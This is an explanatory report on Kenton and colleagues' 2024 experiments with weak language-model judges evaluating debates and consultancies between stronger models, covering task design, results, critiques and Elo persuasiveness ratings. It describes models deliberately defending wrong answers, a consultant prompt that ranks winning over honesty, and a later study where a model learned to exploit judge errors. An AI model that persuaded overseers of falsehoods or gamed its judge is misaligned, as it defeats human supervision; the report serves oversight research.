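# Extractive and closed question-answering tasks in Kenton et al.'s 2024 debate experiments

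## What the experiment compared and how the two kinds of task differ

Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate or compare a model's answers, then training the model to give the kind of answers they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight methods are ways to supervise an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor. One such method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks one. Having two equally capable debaters attack each other's mistakes is meant to help the judge recognise a correct answer that the judge could not have found alone.

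Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using language models in every role. Most of their questions fall into two kinds of task. In an extractive task, the question is about an article that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. In a closed task, there is no article and everyone has the same question and the same two answers, so the stronger models can contribute only better knowledge or reasoning. Most earlier evidence for debate came from extractive tasks, but the problem that scalable oversight addresses looks more like the closed kind.

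### Why a weak model plays the supervisor

Researchers cannot measure a supervisor's accuracy on questions whose answers nobody knows. They therefore use questions with known answers and have models argue in front of a less capable judge that often gets those questions wrong. If the judge's accuracy rises, that is some evidence that the same procedure could help a person supervise a system beyond human ability.

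The judge in this experiment is itself a language model, usually a weaker one than the models whose arguments it evaluates. Kenton and colleagues used models instead of people to save money and time. As a result, the experiment does not show whether humans could follow and correctly judge the arguments of a superhuman AI, which the team calls a key uncertainty. The study is also inference-only, meaning that the researchers prompted models to play the roles and did not train them on the judge's verdicts. The theoretical case that debate leads to accurate supervision depends on such training, so judge accuracy here is a proxy for what debate would achieve as a training method.

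### Debate, consultancy and the two baselines

In a debate, two copies of a model take the names Alice and Bob. The experimenters assign each an answer to defend, and Alice always gets the one listed first. A debate has three rounds by default. In the main experiments, both debaters write at the same time, so each sees only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. They are prompted to present an opening case in the first round, attack the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument in the second, and reply to the opponent's criticisms in the third. Each turn is limited to 150 words, and each debater plans in a private section that the judge never sees. For the main results, the debater model writes four versions of every argument, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro selects the most persuasive. The judge reads the finished transcript and picks an answer.

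In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it between rounds before deciding. The team ran this twice for every question, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once with it defending the incorrect one, so a judge that always believed the consultant would score exactly 50 percent. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on human judgments described above. Kenton and colleagues say more specifically that it simulates a worst case in which the people giving feedback cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They also concede that the even split probably makes consultancy a weak baseline, which is easier for debate to beat.

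In one of Kenton et al.'s transcripts, the consultant had to defend an incorrect answer to the question of when an AI first beat a professional at the board game Go. It claimed that a program had done so in 1996. When the judge asked for the name of the program, the name of the player and a source, the consultant named only a program, Handtalk, and suggested that time had obscured the details. The judge chose the other answer, 2016, which the dataset marks as correct. The judge had only the consultant's evasiveness to go on, since there was no second AI to say that the claim was false.

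Two baselines leave out the stronger models. In the first, answering unaided, the judge sees only the question and the two answers. In the second, answering with the article, the judge also reads the article. Any form of oversight helps only if it makes the judge more accurate than it is unaided. Answering with the article shows roughly how well the judge could do with nothing hidden from it. This second baseline exists only for extractive tasks, because closed tasks have no article.

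### What earlier work on hidden texts had found

Most earlier experiments used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them short stories. In one of the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a text write one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. The arguments did not help people who had not read the full text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a second round in which each side answered the other, but people still did about equally well with or without the arguments.

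Skilled debaters produced different results. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hired members of New York University's debate team. Human judges who could not see the story were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, replaced the human debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit with language models as debaters. Debate raised accuracy from 48 percent unaided to 76 percent for model judges, and from 60 to 88 percent for human judges. With two answers to choose from, the unaided model judges did no better than chance.

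Kenton and colleagues thought that hiding a text from the judge was too artificial a handicap. They expect superhuman AI to surpass people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and showing a person the right document would not close that gap. They also saw two of Khan and colleagues' findings on QuALITY as warnings. First, extra rounds of debate did not raise accuracy, which suggests that the opening statements often decided the outcome and that pointing out an opponent's errors added little. Second, judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. If that is right, much of the gain on QuALITY came from giving the judge verified quotations from the story. Debate is supposed to offer more than that, and a person supervising a superhuman system may have no automatic check to rely on.

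### How the researchers built the tasks

Every task gives the judge two possible answers. When a dataset offered more than two, Kenton et al. usually kept the correct one and picked one of the others at random, but some datasets needed more work.

| Dataset | Subject | Where the two answers come from | What the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extractive** | | | |
| QuALITY | Long texts of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), mostly science fiction | The two-answer set of Khan and colleagues | The story |
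| BoolQ | Wikipedia articles | The questions are already yes-or-no | The article, though perhaps not the fact |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | Correct answer and a random other | An expert's explanation of the correct answer |
| **Closed** | | | |
| MMLU | High-school and college subjects | Correct answer and a random other | Knowledge of the subject |
| GSM8KQA | Grade-school arithmetic problems | Two model-written Python programs, one of which gives the correct result | Skill in following the arithmetic and the code |
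| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | A correct chain of reasoning and a copy with "is" and "is not" exchanged | Care in following deductions |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite popular falsehoods | Correct answer and a random other | Resistance to the falsehood |
| GPQA | As in GPQA-extractive | Correct answer and a random other | Expert knowledge |

For the closed tasks, the last column lists what a weak judge may lack, though how much it lacks depends on the model. A ninth task, MMMU, consists of college-level questions with images that the judge and debaters can all see.

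The extractive tasks differ in how much the judge needs the hidden text. The stories in QuALITY are obscure enough that a judge needs the text to answer. BoolQ asks about facts on Wikipedia, many of which a language model will have learned in training. The researchers recommend BoolQ mainly as a quick first check because its articles are short.

GPQA appears in both the extractive and closed lists, so the same questions can be used with and without a hidden text. The "article" in GPQA-extractive is an expert's detailed explanation of why the correct answer is correct. The judge can't see it, but the debaters can, which gives them the solution to a problem they might have failed on their own. Kenton and colleagues say the explanation makes GPQA much simpler. The debater with the incorrect answer, however, has to find support in a document written to show that a different answer is correct.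 A difference between the two versions could therefore come from hiding the text from the judge, from the debaters' better knowledge, or from evidence that favors the correct answer.

### One question of each kind

The paper's example of an extractive debate comes from BoolQ. The question is whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Alice had to argue for the wrong answer, that they are the same, and Bob had to argue that they are not. According to the article, the common bile duct forms where the common hepatic duct and the cystic duct join.

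Debaters put quoted passages between tags, and a program searches the article for exactly the same string of characters. The program labels the passage as verified if it finds a match and as unverified if it doesn't. Alice quoted the sentence about the joining of the ducts but replaced some words with an ellipsis, so the program marked it as unverified, although the cut preserved the meaning. Bob copied that sentence and the one before it without a break, as the check requires. He also repeated part of the passage in ordinary quotation marks, and the judge is instructed to distrust any quotation in that form.

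Both debaters relied on the same sentence. Alice argued that a duct that helps form another is part of it and therefore the same thing, while Bob argued that two things must be separate before they can join. The program can check whether words appear in the article, but not which inference is sound. Alice's argument would have been just as bad if she had quoted the article perfectly. So even an extractive task requires some reasoning from the judge, though not much in this case.

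The closed example in the NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper comes from GSM8KQA. Joy can read 8 pages of a book in 20 minutes, and the question is how many hours she will need for 120 pages. She reads 24 pages an hour, so the answer is five. The judge has to decide which of two Python functions, `num_hours` or `num_pages`, solves the problem. To create the options, the researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, write 32 programs for each problem. They ran the programs and kept one that produced the correct result and one that did not. Neither the judge nor the debaters can run any code.

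In a closed task, such as a question about a piece of code, the judge can see all the information needed to answer the question. A debater can point to a line of code and explain what it does, and the judge can check the explanation against the code. No program verifies the debater's claims, but the debater also has no hidden evidence to select from.

### What the prompts tell each party

The team adapted its prompts from those of Khan and colleagues and kept the two kinds of task as similar as it could. Debaters in extractive tasks are told that the judge is "unable to see the article", while those in closed tasks are told that the judge "may know less than you". The criteria for winning also differ. Extractive debaters are told that verified passages are crucial and that unverified ones will count against them, while closed debaters are told that clear claims are crucial. Consultants in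 both kinds of task, unlike debaters, are advised that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

The paper states that the closed prompts don't mention the quotation system, but the judge's prompt between rounds of a closed consultancy still includes a warning to "not trust quotes that are not verified", although closed tasks have no way to verify quotes. The prompt for judging closed debates doesn't contain this warning, so the warning could make a judge more suspicious of consultants than of debaters. The effect is probably small, because the warning is part of the instruction for writing the next question, and the researchers removed that instruction in the final round, when the judge gives its answer.

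### Scale and models

The researchers drew 128 questions from each of the nine tasks and made about 5 million calls to language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the arguments in the main experiments. The judges were Google's small open model Gemma 7B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Newer models have since surpassed all four. Gemini 1.5 Pro's training had rewarded honesty, among other things, which may have weakened its arguments for incorrect answers.

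The capability gap between judge and debaters depends on both the judge and the kind of task. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judges copies of itself on an extractive task, the debaters' only advantage is that they can read the article, which is hidden from the judge. On a closed task, the debaters have no advantage over this judge, so Kenton and colleagues put little weight on that case. They also suspected that Gemma 7B was too weak a judge to reveal much, which left GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges of the closed questions.

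## Judge accuracy when each AI is assigned an answer

When Kenton and colleagues assigned each AI an answer to defend, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both extractive and closed tasks. In extractive tasks, every judge except the weakest was also more accurate with debate than when answering unaided. In closed tasks, one judge improved over the same baseline by a barely statistically significant margin, one showed no significant change, and two got worse.

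| Judge | Extractive: debate against unaided | Closed: debate against unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Each entry pools all the datasets of one kind, for a total of 384 extractive questions or 640 closed ones. The paper shows the accuracies in charts, and its text reports the direction of differences and p-values but no percentages.

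In extractive tasks, every judge was most accurate when it read the article itself. Even Gemma 7B, a weak model, did better with the full article than with the passages and arguments that a stronger model drew from it. The team had said that matching this baseline would be strong evidence for debate, but debate fell short of it. For comparison, Khan and colleagues' model judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reached 76 percent accuracy on QuALITY with debate and 92.5 percent when they read the story.

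The closed results also have a precedent in that paper. Khan and colleagues tested debate on ten standard datasets, with GPT-4 as both judge and debaters, and debate did worse than the best simpler prompting method on all of them except TruthfulQA. Anthropic's Claude 2, a weaker judge, did no better with GPT-4 debates on questions from datasets such as MMLU than without them. A judge may already be able to answer such questions correctly, and the debate then exposes it to a persuasive case for the wrong answer. This probably happened with Gemini 1.5 Pro, because the debaters were copies of it and could offer little new information.

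### How strong the closed results are

The team used a paired permutation test to find out which differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The test is paired because the judge answers the same questions under both methods, so hard questions lower both scores. If debate and answering unaided were equally good, swapping their results on any question would change nothing on average. The test makes these swaps at random, question by question, and recalculates the difference in accuracy. The p-value is roughly the share of 10,000 such shuffles in which the difference was at least as large as the real one. The team called a difference significant if this share was below 5 percent.

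Only the questions on which the two methods disagree affect the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge got 88 of 640 questions right only after a debate and 62 right only when unaided. Debate would then have a gain of 26 questions, or about 4 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.04. An experiment of this size could easily miss a true gain of 2 or 3 points.

GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037 is weaker evidence than it would be if the team had tested only one judge. They made the same comparison for four judges, and more comparisons make it likelier that at least one falls below the 0.05 threshold by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0125, and GPT-3.5's result would not meet it. Gemini 1.0 Pro's p-value of 0.1 doesn't show that debate had no effect on that judge, since a small gain could easily produce it. The team's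 summary, that debate had a small benefit or none, seems right to me for these two judges.

The team reasonably gives these two judges more weight than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no disadvantage for debate to overcome. Setting Gemma 7B aside is more questionable, because debate is meant for cases in which the debaters are far more capable than the judge, and Gemma 7B was the furthest behind. If debate stops working when the capability gap is large, it will be less useful for supervising superhuman systems.

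A side experiment gives some support to the team's more mundane explanation, that Gemma 7B is too weak a model. When the researchers added six worked examples to the judge's prompt, Gemma 7B failed to give usable answers after debates on three of the datasets, apparently because the text was too long for it. A human supervisor would not have that problem. Still, the weakest judge also had the largest gap, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

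The results for MMMU, the dataset with images, add little. They cover just 128 questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro again judged copies of itself because it was the only model used that could process images. Judge accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and answering unaided (p = 0.11). The main text says that consultancy did significantly worse than the other methods, but an appendix says that the difference between debate and consultancy did not have a low p-value for this task. Both statements remain in the version published at NeurIPS, so the abstract's claim that debate beats consultancy on all tasks is uncertain for MMMU.

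### Why consultancy is easy to beat

In half of all consultancies, the consultant argues for the wrong answer and the judge never hears a case for the right one. In a debate, one of the debaters always argues for the right answer. This alone would give debate an advantage over consultancy, even if the debaters never found a flaw in each other's arguments.

Consultancy can even leave a judge worse off than no help at all. Take an invented judge that is right 70 percent of the time unaided. When the consultant defends the correct answer, the judge is right 85 percent of the time, and when the consultant defends the incorrect answer, it is right 40 percent of the time. With an even split, its accuracy is

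(85 + 40) / 2 = 62.5 percent.

The honest consultant raises the judge's accuracy by 15 points, and the dishonest one lowers it by 30. If a debate brought this judge to 68 percent accuracy, debate would comfortably beat consultancy but still be worse than having the judge answer without help.

Much of consultancy's low accuracy comes from assigning the consultant the right answer only half the time. If the consultant were right in a share *q* of cases and nothing else changed, the judge's accuracy would be 40 + 45*q* percent, which passes 70 percent when the consultant is right more than two-thirds of the time. Real models are usually right more often than that on questions like these, so an even split makes the consultant unusually unreliable. This is reasonable for simulating a worst case, but it means that a win over consultancy is little evidence of whether debate is useful.

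The problem is worse in closed tasks, because a dishonest consultant can lower a judge's accuracy more when the judge already knows many of the answers. On QuALITY, an unaided judge is close to guessing, so a dishonest consultant can't lower its accuracy much. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges were slightly more accurate with consultancy (54 percent) than unaided (48 percent).

Length may also have favoured debate. Kenton and colleagues limited each consultant and debater to 150 words per turn, so over three rounds a debate could contain 900 words of argument and a consultancy only 450. Khan and colleagues had allowed consultants 300 words per turn to equalise the totals.

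### Does debate help by delivering evidence?

An obvious explanation for the split between task types is that only extractive debates give the judge pieces of a hidden article.

Khan and colleagues compared debates with quotations only, arguments only, and both together, and found that judges did best with quotations only. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, played the debaters and the judge. Judges did worst with arguments only, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Quotations only led by a wide margin, and the ordering was the same in consultancy. Adding free argument to the quotations helped the wrong side more than the right one, but the researchers kept arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read.

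Their human judges also depended on quotations, with 81 percent of survey respondents saying they mostly relied on them to decide. The researchers then read every case that a human judge got wrong. In 67 percent of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotes poorly, while the judge's faulty logic played a part in only 2 percent.

However, the evidence explanation can't be complete, because consultants in extractive tasks also provide verified passages, and debate still beats consultancy there. A consultancy has no opponent to quote the passages that the consultant leaves out. In 74 percent of the failed consultancies in Khan and colleagues' study, the human judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opponent with access to the same story has good reason to supply that evidence. So the opponent does help in extractive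 tasks, though it may mostly do so by improving the selection of quotes.

GPQA should be the best test of this explanation because it has both extractive and closed versions, but Kenton and colleagues don't return to the comparison when they discuss their results. The comparison would be hard to interpret because the expert's explanation in the extractive version also helps the debaters. The debaters may need that help, since Khan and colleagues tried closed debates on GPQA and had the impression that the debaters didn't know enough to argue persuasively.

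### Why judges get closed questions wrong

In a closed task, the judge hears arguments without verified quotations, which was the worst of the three conditions on QuALITY. The comparison is inexact because the judge in some closed tasks can check an argument against the question itself. The clearest example is PrOntoQA, a dataset of logic puzzles. A puzzle might give a set of rules, state that Fae is a cat, and ask whether Fae is herbivorous. The judge has every premise and only needs to follow the deductions.

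Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA, and sorted them by the cause of the error.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Logical error by the judge | 11 | 1 |
| Poor debating on the correct side | 1 | 2 |
| Ambiguous question | 0 | 6 |
| Judge overlooked part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| Answer depended on outside information | 0 | 1 |

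The PrOntoQA failures are more discouraging for debate. The debater with the correct answer often identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, as it should in theory, but the judge failed to make use of this. Debate relies on the assumption that an error is easier to recognise once someone has pointed it out than to find alone, and in these cases recognising it was still too hard for the judge.

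Half of the TruthfulQA failures are little evidence about debate, because the questions were ambiguous and the debater with the supposedly wrong answer won by reading the question in a way that supported it. Some of these verdicts may have been defensible. The one case that depended on outside information is closer to the problem that Khan and colleagues saw in debates without quotations, where two debaters can make opposite factual claims and the judge cannot check either.

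The 24 transcripts are a small sample, and all of them come from debates that went wrong, so they can't show how often a debater's criticism prevented a judge's mistake. They also all come from the judge that was as capable as the debaters. A weaker judge would presumably make more logical errors, but it might also benefit more from good criticism.

### Changes to the procedure that made little difference

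The team repeated the experiment with several changes to see whether the results depended on details of the setup. Most of the changes had no significant effect on accuracy.

Cutting the number of rounds from three to one did not make judges significantly less accurate. Because both debaters write at the same time, a one-round debate consists of two opening statements with no rebuttals. Rebuttals are supposed to be the main advantage of debate, but the researchers detected no benefit from them. Cutting rounds also did not significantly reduce accuracy in consultancy, where the judge's questions are answered only in later rounds. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that further rounds of questioning made judges more accurate in consultancy on QuALITY, because consultants defending the wrong answer became less persuasive.

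Generating four versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one didn't help either, as accuracy was about the same with the first version. The team regards both findings as mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, because picking the most persuasive of several arguments is a simple approximation of training a debater to win. They add that trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds better.

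Adding six worked examples to the judge's prompt did not significantly improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues had found that two to four examples helped stronger judges, raising GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 6 percentage points, but did not help GPT-3.5.

Surprisingly, asking the judge to reason in writing before it answered either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning pays less attention to the better reasoning in the transcript. In the main experiments, the judge had to state its answer immediately, with or without a debate. None of the four judges had been trained to reason at length, and judges with that training might behave differently.

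The order of the debaters also had little effect on accuracy. Letting Bob read Alice's argument before writing his own made no significant difference, although it gave him the last word. Judges often favoured the answer in one position, first or second, and did so more in debates than under the other methods. Running each question again with the answers swapped left average accuracy about the same, so the team recommends randomising the order instead.

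### Had the judges memorised the questions?

The closed tasks use public datasets, and the judges may have seen some of the questions during training. A reader who wanted to replicate the study raised this with the team, arguing that debate can't improve on answering unaided if the judge already remembers the answer. The weak results on closed tasks might therefore reflect the judge's memory more than the effectiveness of debate.

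A member of the team replied that they had probably not checked for memorisation in any depth, but that it could not be the main explanation. No method came close to 100 percent accuracy, so the judges could not have memorised every question, and debate could have shown an advantage on the rest.

This answers the strongest version of the objection. A weaker version still holds, because memorised questions dilute any effect debate has on the rest. To use invented numbers again, if a judge had memorised half of the questions and debate raised its accuracy by 6 points on the other half, the overall gain would be only 3 points, which could easily go undetected in a test with 640 questions. The stories in QuALITY are more obscure, so the problem should be smaller there, which could explain some of the contrast between extractive and closed tasks. The team member accepted that leakage would have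 some effect but suspected that the wording of the prompts was a bigger source of bias.

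## Results when the AI chooses its answer, and when debaters are stronger

Because the even split makes consultants unusually unreliable, Kenton and colleagues also tested settings where the AI defends the answer it would choose itself. In open consultancy, a single consultant argues for its own choice. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, argues for its own choice, and the other has to defend the alternative.

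### The case for letting the AI choose

Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed the first of these methods for an AI that knows more than people do and might be working against them. Roger argued that letting such an AI choose which answer to defend can work if developers train it, as the consultant, to be as convincing as possible. The consultant picks an answer and justifies it, a trusted judge rates how likely the answer is to be correct, and the rating is the consultant's reward. If correct answers are easier to defend than incorrect ones, the consultant gets the most reward by choosing correct answers, whatever its own aims are. After training, developers take the consultant's choice as the answer and no longer need the judge.

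Roger thought open consultancy could even beat debate when the judge is erratic. If correct answers are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any particular argument is mostly noise, the noise would decide most debates and the judge would be right only about half the time. An open consultant can't predict the noise, so its best strategy is always to pick the side that is more convincing on average, which is the correct one.

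This reasoning assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the judge also sees a rival one. In a reply to the post, a scalable oversight researcher rejected that assumption. A consultant could give a non-expert judge equally plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and the judge might accept whichever one they were given. In a debate the judge sees both and can compare them. Roger accepted that interactions between arguments often matter and that debate would probably work better for very capable AIs, but thought that only experiments could show when the difference becomes important.

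He put the probability that a trained open consultant would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY at 70 percent.

### How the team produced the open results

Kenton and colleagues already had two consultancies for every question, one for each answer. They kept the one in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly, so they did not train a consultant or run new conversations. For debates, they labelled the debater defending that answer as the protagonist. In extractive tasks, the model had read the article before giving its direct answer. Its direct answer was correct for 88 percent of extractive questions and 84 percent of closed ones.

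Because of this shortcut, no AI chose a side during a conversation, and the judge had no reason to think that the consultant believed what it was saying. The shortcut also gives open debate almost exactly the same accuracy as debate with assigned roles, since the transcripts and verdicts are the same and only the labels are new. Moving from assigned to open roles could therefore change accuracy only in consultancy.

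The first version of the paper contained an error in these results. Roger noticed that weak judges would have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant, which led Kenton to recheck the code. The filter had used the weak judge's own direct answer, instead of the consultant's, to decide which side the consultant would choose. The team corrected the results within days, and everything below refers to the corrected version.

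### Open consultancy catches up with debate

Debate beat consultancy in both kinds of task when the AI was assigned an answer to argue for, but it lost this advantage in the open versions, where the AI chose its answer. In extractive tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. In closed tasks, the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did about equally well with both, while the weaker judges did worse with open debate.

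The extractive result is in the direction Roger predicted, although his prediction was about a trained consultant. It arose because judges sided with the consultant at least as often as with the protagonist of a debate, and the consultant was usually right. According to Kenton, the weaker judges' accuracy in open consultancy was about the same as that of the consultant's own direct answers after the correction, which a judge can achieve by accepting nearly everything the consultant says.

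A different picture appears when the questions are split by whether the AI chose correctly.

| | AI chose the correct answer | AI chose the incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | Judge usually right | Judge usually wrong |
| Open debate | Judge right somewhat less often | Judge right much more often |

According to the paper's summary of the top row, judges were equally convinced by the consultant whether it was right or wrong. If so, the judge's agreement doesn't indicate whether the consultant's answer is correct. In a debate, a protagonist that has chosen the wrong answer faces an opponent defending the correct one, and judges often noticed the mistake. But when the protagonist has chosen correctly, the opponent must argue for a false answer and sometimes convinces the judge.

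Judges were also worse at catching a wrong answer when the consultant had chosen it, as in open consultancy, than when the experimenters had assigned it. When the answer was correct, it made little difference who had chosen it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. This is a problem for any method of this kind, because the judge is needed most when the model is wrong, and those questions tend to be harder for the judge too.

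Kenton and colleagues suggested a version in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may agree, so that neither has to argue against a correct answer. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) followed Kenton's advice and let their critic agree with the first speaker.

### Overall accuracy against catching errors

Two invented judges show how a less accurate judge can be the better supervisor. Both hear an AI that chooses correctly in 84 percent of closed questions. The first judge always agrees with the AI. The second is right 85 percent of the time when the AI is right and 50 percent of the time when the AI is wrong, so its accuracy is

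0.84 × 85 + 0.16 × 50 = 79.4 percent.

| Per 1,000 questions | Always agrees | Sometimes disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices accepted, out of 840 | 840 | 714 |
| Incorrect choices accepted, out of 160 | 160 | 80 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 79.4% |
| Share of accepted choices that are correct | 84% | 90% |

The second judge corrects half of the wrong answers (80) but overturns 126 right ones, so it scores lower than the first judge, which catches no errors. The first judge would be preferable if someone only wanted the best available answer to each question.

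For training, catching errors matters more. A judge that always agrees gives the AI the same reward whatever it answers, so the AI has no reason to correct its mistakes. Kenton and colleagues write that the most important thing for a weak judge to do in training is perhaps to notice when the stronger model is wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rewarding a bad answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward.

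Catching half of the errors would still be a weak training signal. If the judge is equally likely to pick either answer to a question, the AI can expect the same reward for both and learns nothing. Training in debate corrects a mistake only if the judge picks the correct answer to that question more than half the time. The paper reports how often judges caught errors on average, which doesn't show how many individual questions would meet this condition.

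Accuracy is also misleading when the AI is usually right. In one experiment by Elasky and colleagues, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 judging the newer Opus 4.6, a judge that always agreed with the consultant would have been 60.8 percent accurate. They therefore prefer macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two. The same judge would get only 0.378 out of 1 on macro-F1.

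### Does the setup reward simply trusting the stronger model?

In *AI #72*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) criticised the experiment for a related reason. He wrote that Gemini 1.5 Pro is not trying to deceive anyone, so a weak judge such as Gemma 7B would probably score worse with any strategy other than trusting Gemini's answer. He took the results to show how hard it is to get a judge to do better than that. But such trust fails catastrophically when the stronger model is wrong or dishonest, which is the case scalable oversight exists for. He concluded that the setup seemed to avoid the actual problems.

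Kenton replied that this claim was probably too strong. In theory, a judge should be able to do better than trusting the stronger model, even an honest one, because honest models also make mistakes that an opponent can expose. He described the results as mixed evidence on whether this happens in practice. He also stressed that the experiment was inference-only, intended to find out which tasks and baselines were worth using before putting far more resources into training.

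Mowshowitz's criticism fits open consultancy well, since always accepting the consultant's choice would give 84 or 88 percent accuracy without supervision, but it fits the experiments with assigned roles less well. A judge that always trusts an assigned consultant scores 50 percent, and in a debate both sides are copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so trusting Gemini does not tell the judge which side to pick. In a reply to Roger's post, one of the researchers behind the earlier debate studies gave this as a reason for the even split. If a model is known to be right 90 percent of the time, people can get 90 percent accuracy by always deferring to it, so it is hard to see what any supervision method adds.

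His broader point still holds despite the reply. On closed tasks, weaker judges using debate were less accurate than the stronger model answering alone, so debate was a worse way to get answers from an honest model than just asking it. The evidence for debate is that judges caught more errors, and whether that is worth the lost accuracy depends on what happens when a model is trained on the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They found that a model trained without a critic learned to exploit the judge's errors, while the judge's performance held up when training included debate.

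Mowshowitz also objected that the paper ignored how much computing power debate requires. He cited an estimate from Anthropic's model Claude that a debate takes 8 to 10 times as much as a direct question, before accounting for the debaters being larger models than the judge. Kenton replied that debate is meant for use in training, and that developers could normally ask the trained model once, without a debate.

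### Measuring how persuasive a debater is

Debate is supposed to keep working as AI improves, so better debaters should make judges more accurate, or at least no less accurate. But a better debater is also better at defending a wrong answer. To see which effect is larger, Kenton and colleagues had models of different strengths debate each other and rated them with the Elo system used in chess.

The five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that used the most persuasive of four drafts. Each wrote only opening arguments. The team sampled 512 pairings, drawn equally from the datasets, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them. A debater wins when the judge picks its answer, even if that answer is wrong, so the rating measures persuasiveness rather than honesty.

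If debater *i* has rating *Eᵢ* and debater *j* has rating *Eⱼ*, the predicted share of debates that *i* wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*Eⱼ* − *Eᵢ*)/500)).

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the ratings. If *i* is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.2, 10 to that power is about 0.63, and the predicted win rate is 1/1.63, or about 61 percent. The researchers chose the ratings whose predicted win rates best matched the observed ones.

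They then calculated a second set of ratings that treats each debater as two players, one defending correct answers and one defending incorrect answers. The gap between the two ratings is the advantage of defending the correct answer. When a model debates a copy of itself, this gap also determines the judge's accuracy, because the judge is right whenever the correct side wins. A gap of 100 points implies that the judge is right about 61 percent of the time, and a gap of 300 points implies about 80 percent. If a new model were 200 points more persuasive on both sides, the gap would be unchanged, so the judge would be no more accurate.

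### Stronger debaters helped mainly in extractive tasks

All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, especially in closed tasks. In extractive tasks, this advantage seemed to grow slightly as debaters became more persuasive, and judges were more accurate with stronger debaters. In closed tasks, the advantage showed no clear trend, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and judge accuracy differed little from debater to debater.

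The improvement was smaller and less consistent than the one Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY. The paper's conclusion says that stronger debaters led to higher accuracy "across tasks", but Kenton's summary thread, which Mowshowitz quotes, limits the trend to extractive tasks, a narrower claim that fits the results better.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the judge depends on the debaters. A judge who can't see the article learns about it only from the debaters, so their skill can change the verdict. In a closed task, the judge may reach the same answer whoever is arguing.

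The choice of judge probably adds to this effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro was at least as capable as every debater it judged, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges weaker than the debaters. On a closed question, it had little to learn from Gemma 7B or GPT-3.5 and could often see through their arguments. The team repeated the analysis with the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge and got somewhat similar results, except that Gemma 7B's ratings rose relative to the others. Both Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. The team suspects that they favour text from their own model family, which would distort the ratings as a measure of debating skill.

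Selecting the best of four drafts appeared to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating, although it had not made judges significantly more accurate. The ratings are based only on opening arguments, so they can't show whether stronger models are also better at exposing an opponent's mistakes.

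## Later experiments in which the judge sees everything

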